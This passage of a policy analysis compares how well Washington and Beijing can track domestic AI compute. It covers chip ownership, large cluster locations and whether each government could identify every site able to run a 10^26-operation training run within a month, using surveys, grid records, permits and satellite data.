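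Much of the disagreement is about whether to count what a government has on file or what it could get by asking. The table compares the two governments mainly on what they have now, except in the last row.

| Question | Washington | Beijing | Better placed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute is there? | No official total, but good sales data from a few companies | Quarterly totals from operators' reports | Beijing | Low |
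| Who owns the chips? | Mostly large, listed companies | Good records for Huawei and legal imports, poor ones for smuggled chips | Washington | Medium |
| Where are the large clusters? | Permits and utility files, with no federal list | A count of 52 large sites, plus grid records | Beijing | Medium |
| What are they running? | Voluntary contact with developers | Cloud logs, and model filings after training | Neither | High |
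| Could it stop a run? | Only with the company's help or a legal fight | Yes, if officials know about the run | Beijing | High |

Confidence in the first row is low because China's official figures may be inaccurate. Its official bodies give different totals, which may leave out some of the smuggled chips. An American total compiled from the records of Nvidia and the big cloud companies might be more accurate, but the US government doesn't appear to have compiled one.

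The fourth row could easily change. If BIS had finalised its 2024 rule, Washington would probably know much more about what its clusters are running than Beijing knows about its own, because it would hear about the largest runs before they started.

### Could either government name every site within a month?

Suppose both governments had a month to list every site in their own country that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Such a run would take about 32,000 H100s or 14,000 Blackwell B200s. Even the Blackwells would need about 32 megawatts with cooling, and satellites can reliably find data centres a third that size.

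In Washington, BIS could send another mandatory survey if the Defense Production Act's powers were in force. Last time, the survey went out 88 days after the president's order, and the proposed rule would have given companies another 30 days to answer. At that pace BIS would miss the deadline by almost three months. But it already has a survey to copy, and could telephone the big cloud companies and developers on the first day. If they cooperated, officials would probably know about most of the sites within a week.

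The rest would be harder, because some sites belong to newer cloud companies or to landlords whose tenants own the chips. Officials could ask Nvidia for every customer that had bought more than 10,000 chips, then match the names with permits and satellite images. A company that generates its own electricity might be missing from utility records, but its turbines would normally need an air permit. If one company refused to answer and went to court, the list could remain incomplete past the deadline, even if the location of its data centre was well known.

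Beijing would start with the 52 facilities that have more than 10,000 accelerators. If the underlying reports were honest and up to date, every site able to complete the run with H100s or B200s would be among them. To find sites whose owners had lied, officials could ask the two grid companies for every customer with a steady load above about 25 megawatts, rule out the known factories, and send inspectors to the rest. A large cluster of smuggled chips would need that much power too. Officials would be most likely to miss clusters that share a meter with an aluminium smelter or that opened during the month.

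Beijing could probably name every site, or all but a few, within a month. Washington's list might be just as complete if companies cooperated, but Washington probably could not be sure that it had every site. This judgement is based on each government's powers, because neither is known to have tried. It also assumes that Chinese ministries and grid companies would share their data quickly, which they may never have done for this purpose.

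Both governments would probably miss the run if the developer split it among 32 sites of 1,000 H100s each, because officials would have to add up each user's chips across sites. Washington might do this better, since American developers have less reason to hide which chips they control.

### What each government knows about the other's chips

Washington knows much less about compute in China than about its own. It has licence applications for legal exports, whatever Nvidia and other companies tell it, and intelligence that it seldom publishes. The accusation about DeepSeek's Blackwells in Inner Mongolia suggests that it sometimes knows about a particular site. But Dorsey wrote of advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go" in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). At the Senate hearing in December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited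 "troubling reports" that chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senators may also see classified estimates, but Scott said the committee was only beginning its search for facts.

Beijing has an easier time finding out about American compute. Its analysts can read public company accounts, local permits and satellite studies, so they may know almost as much as officials in Washington about where large American data centres are.
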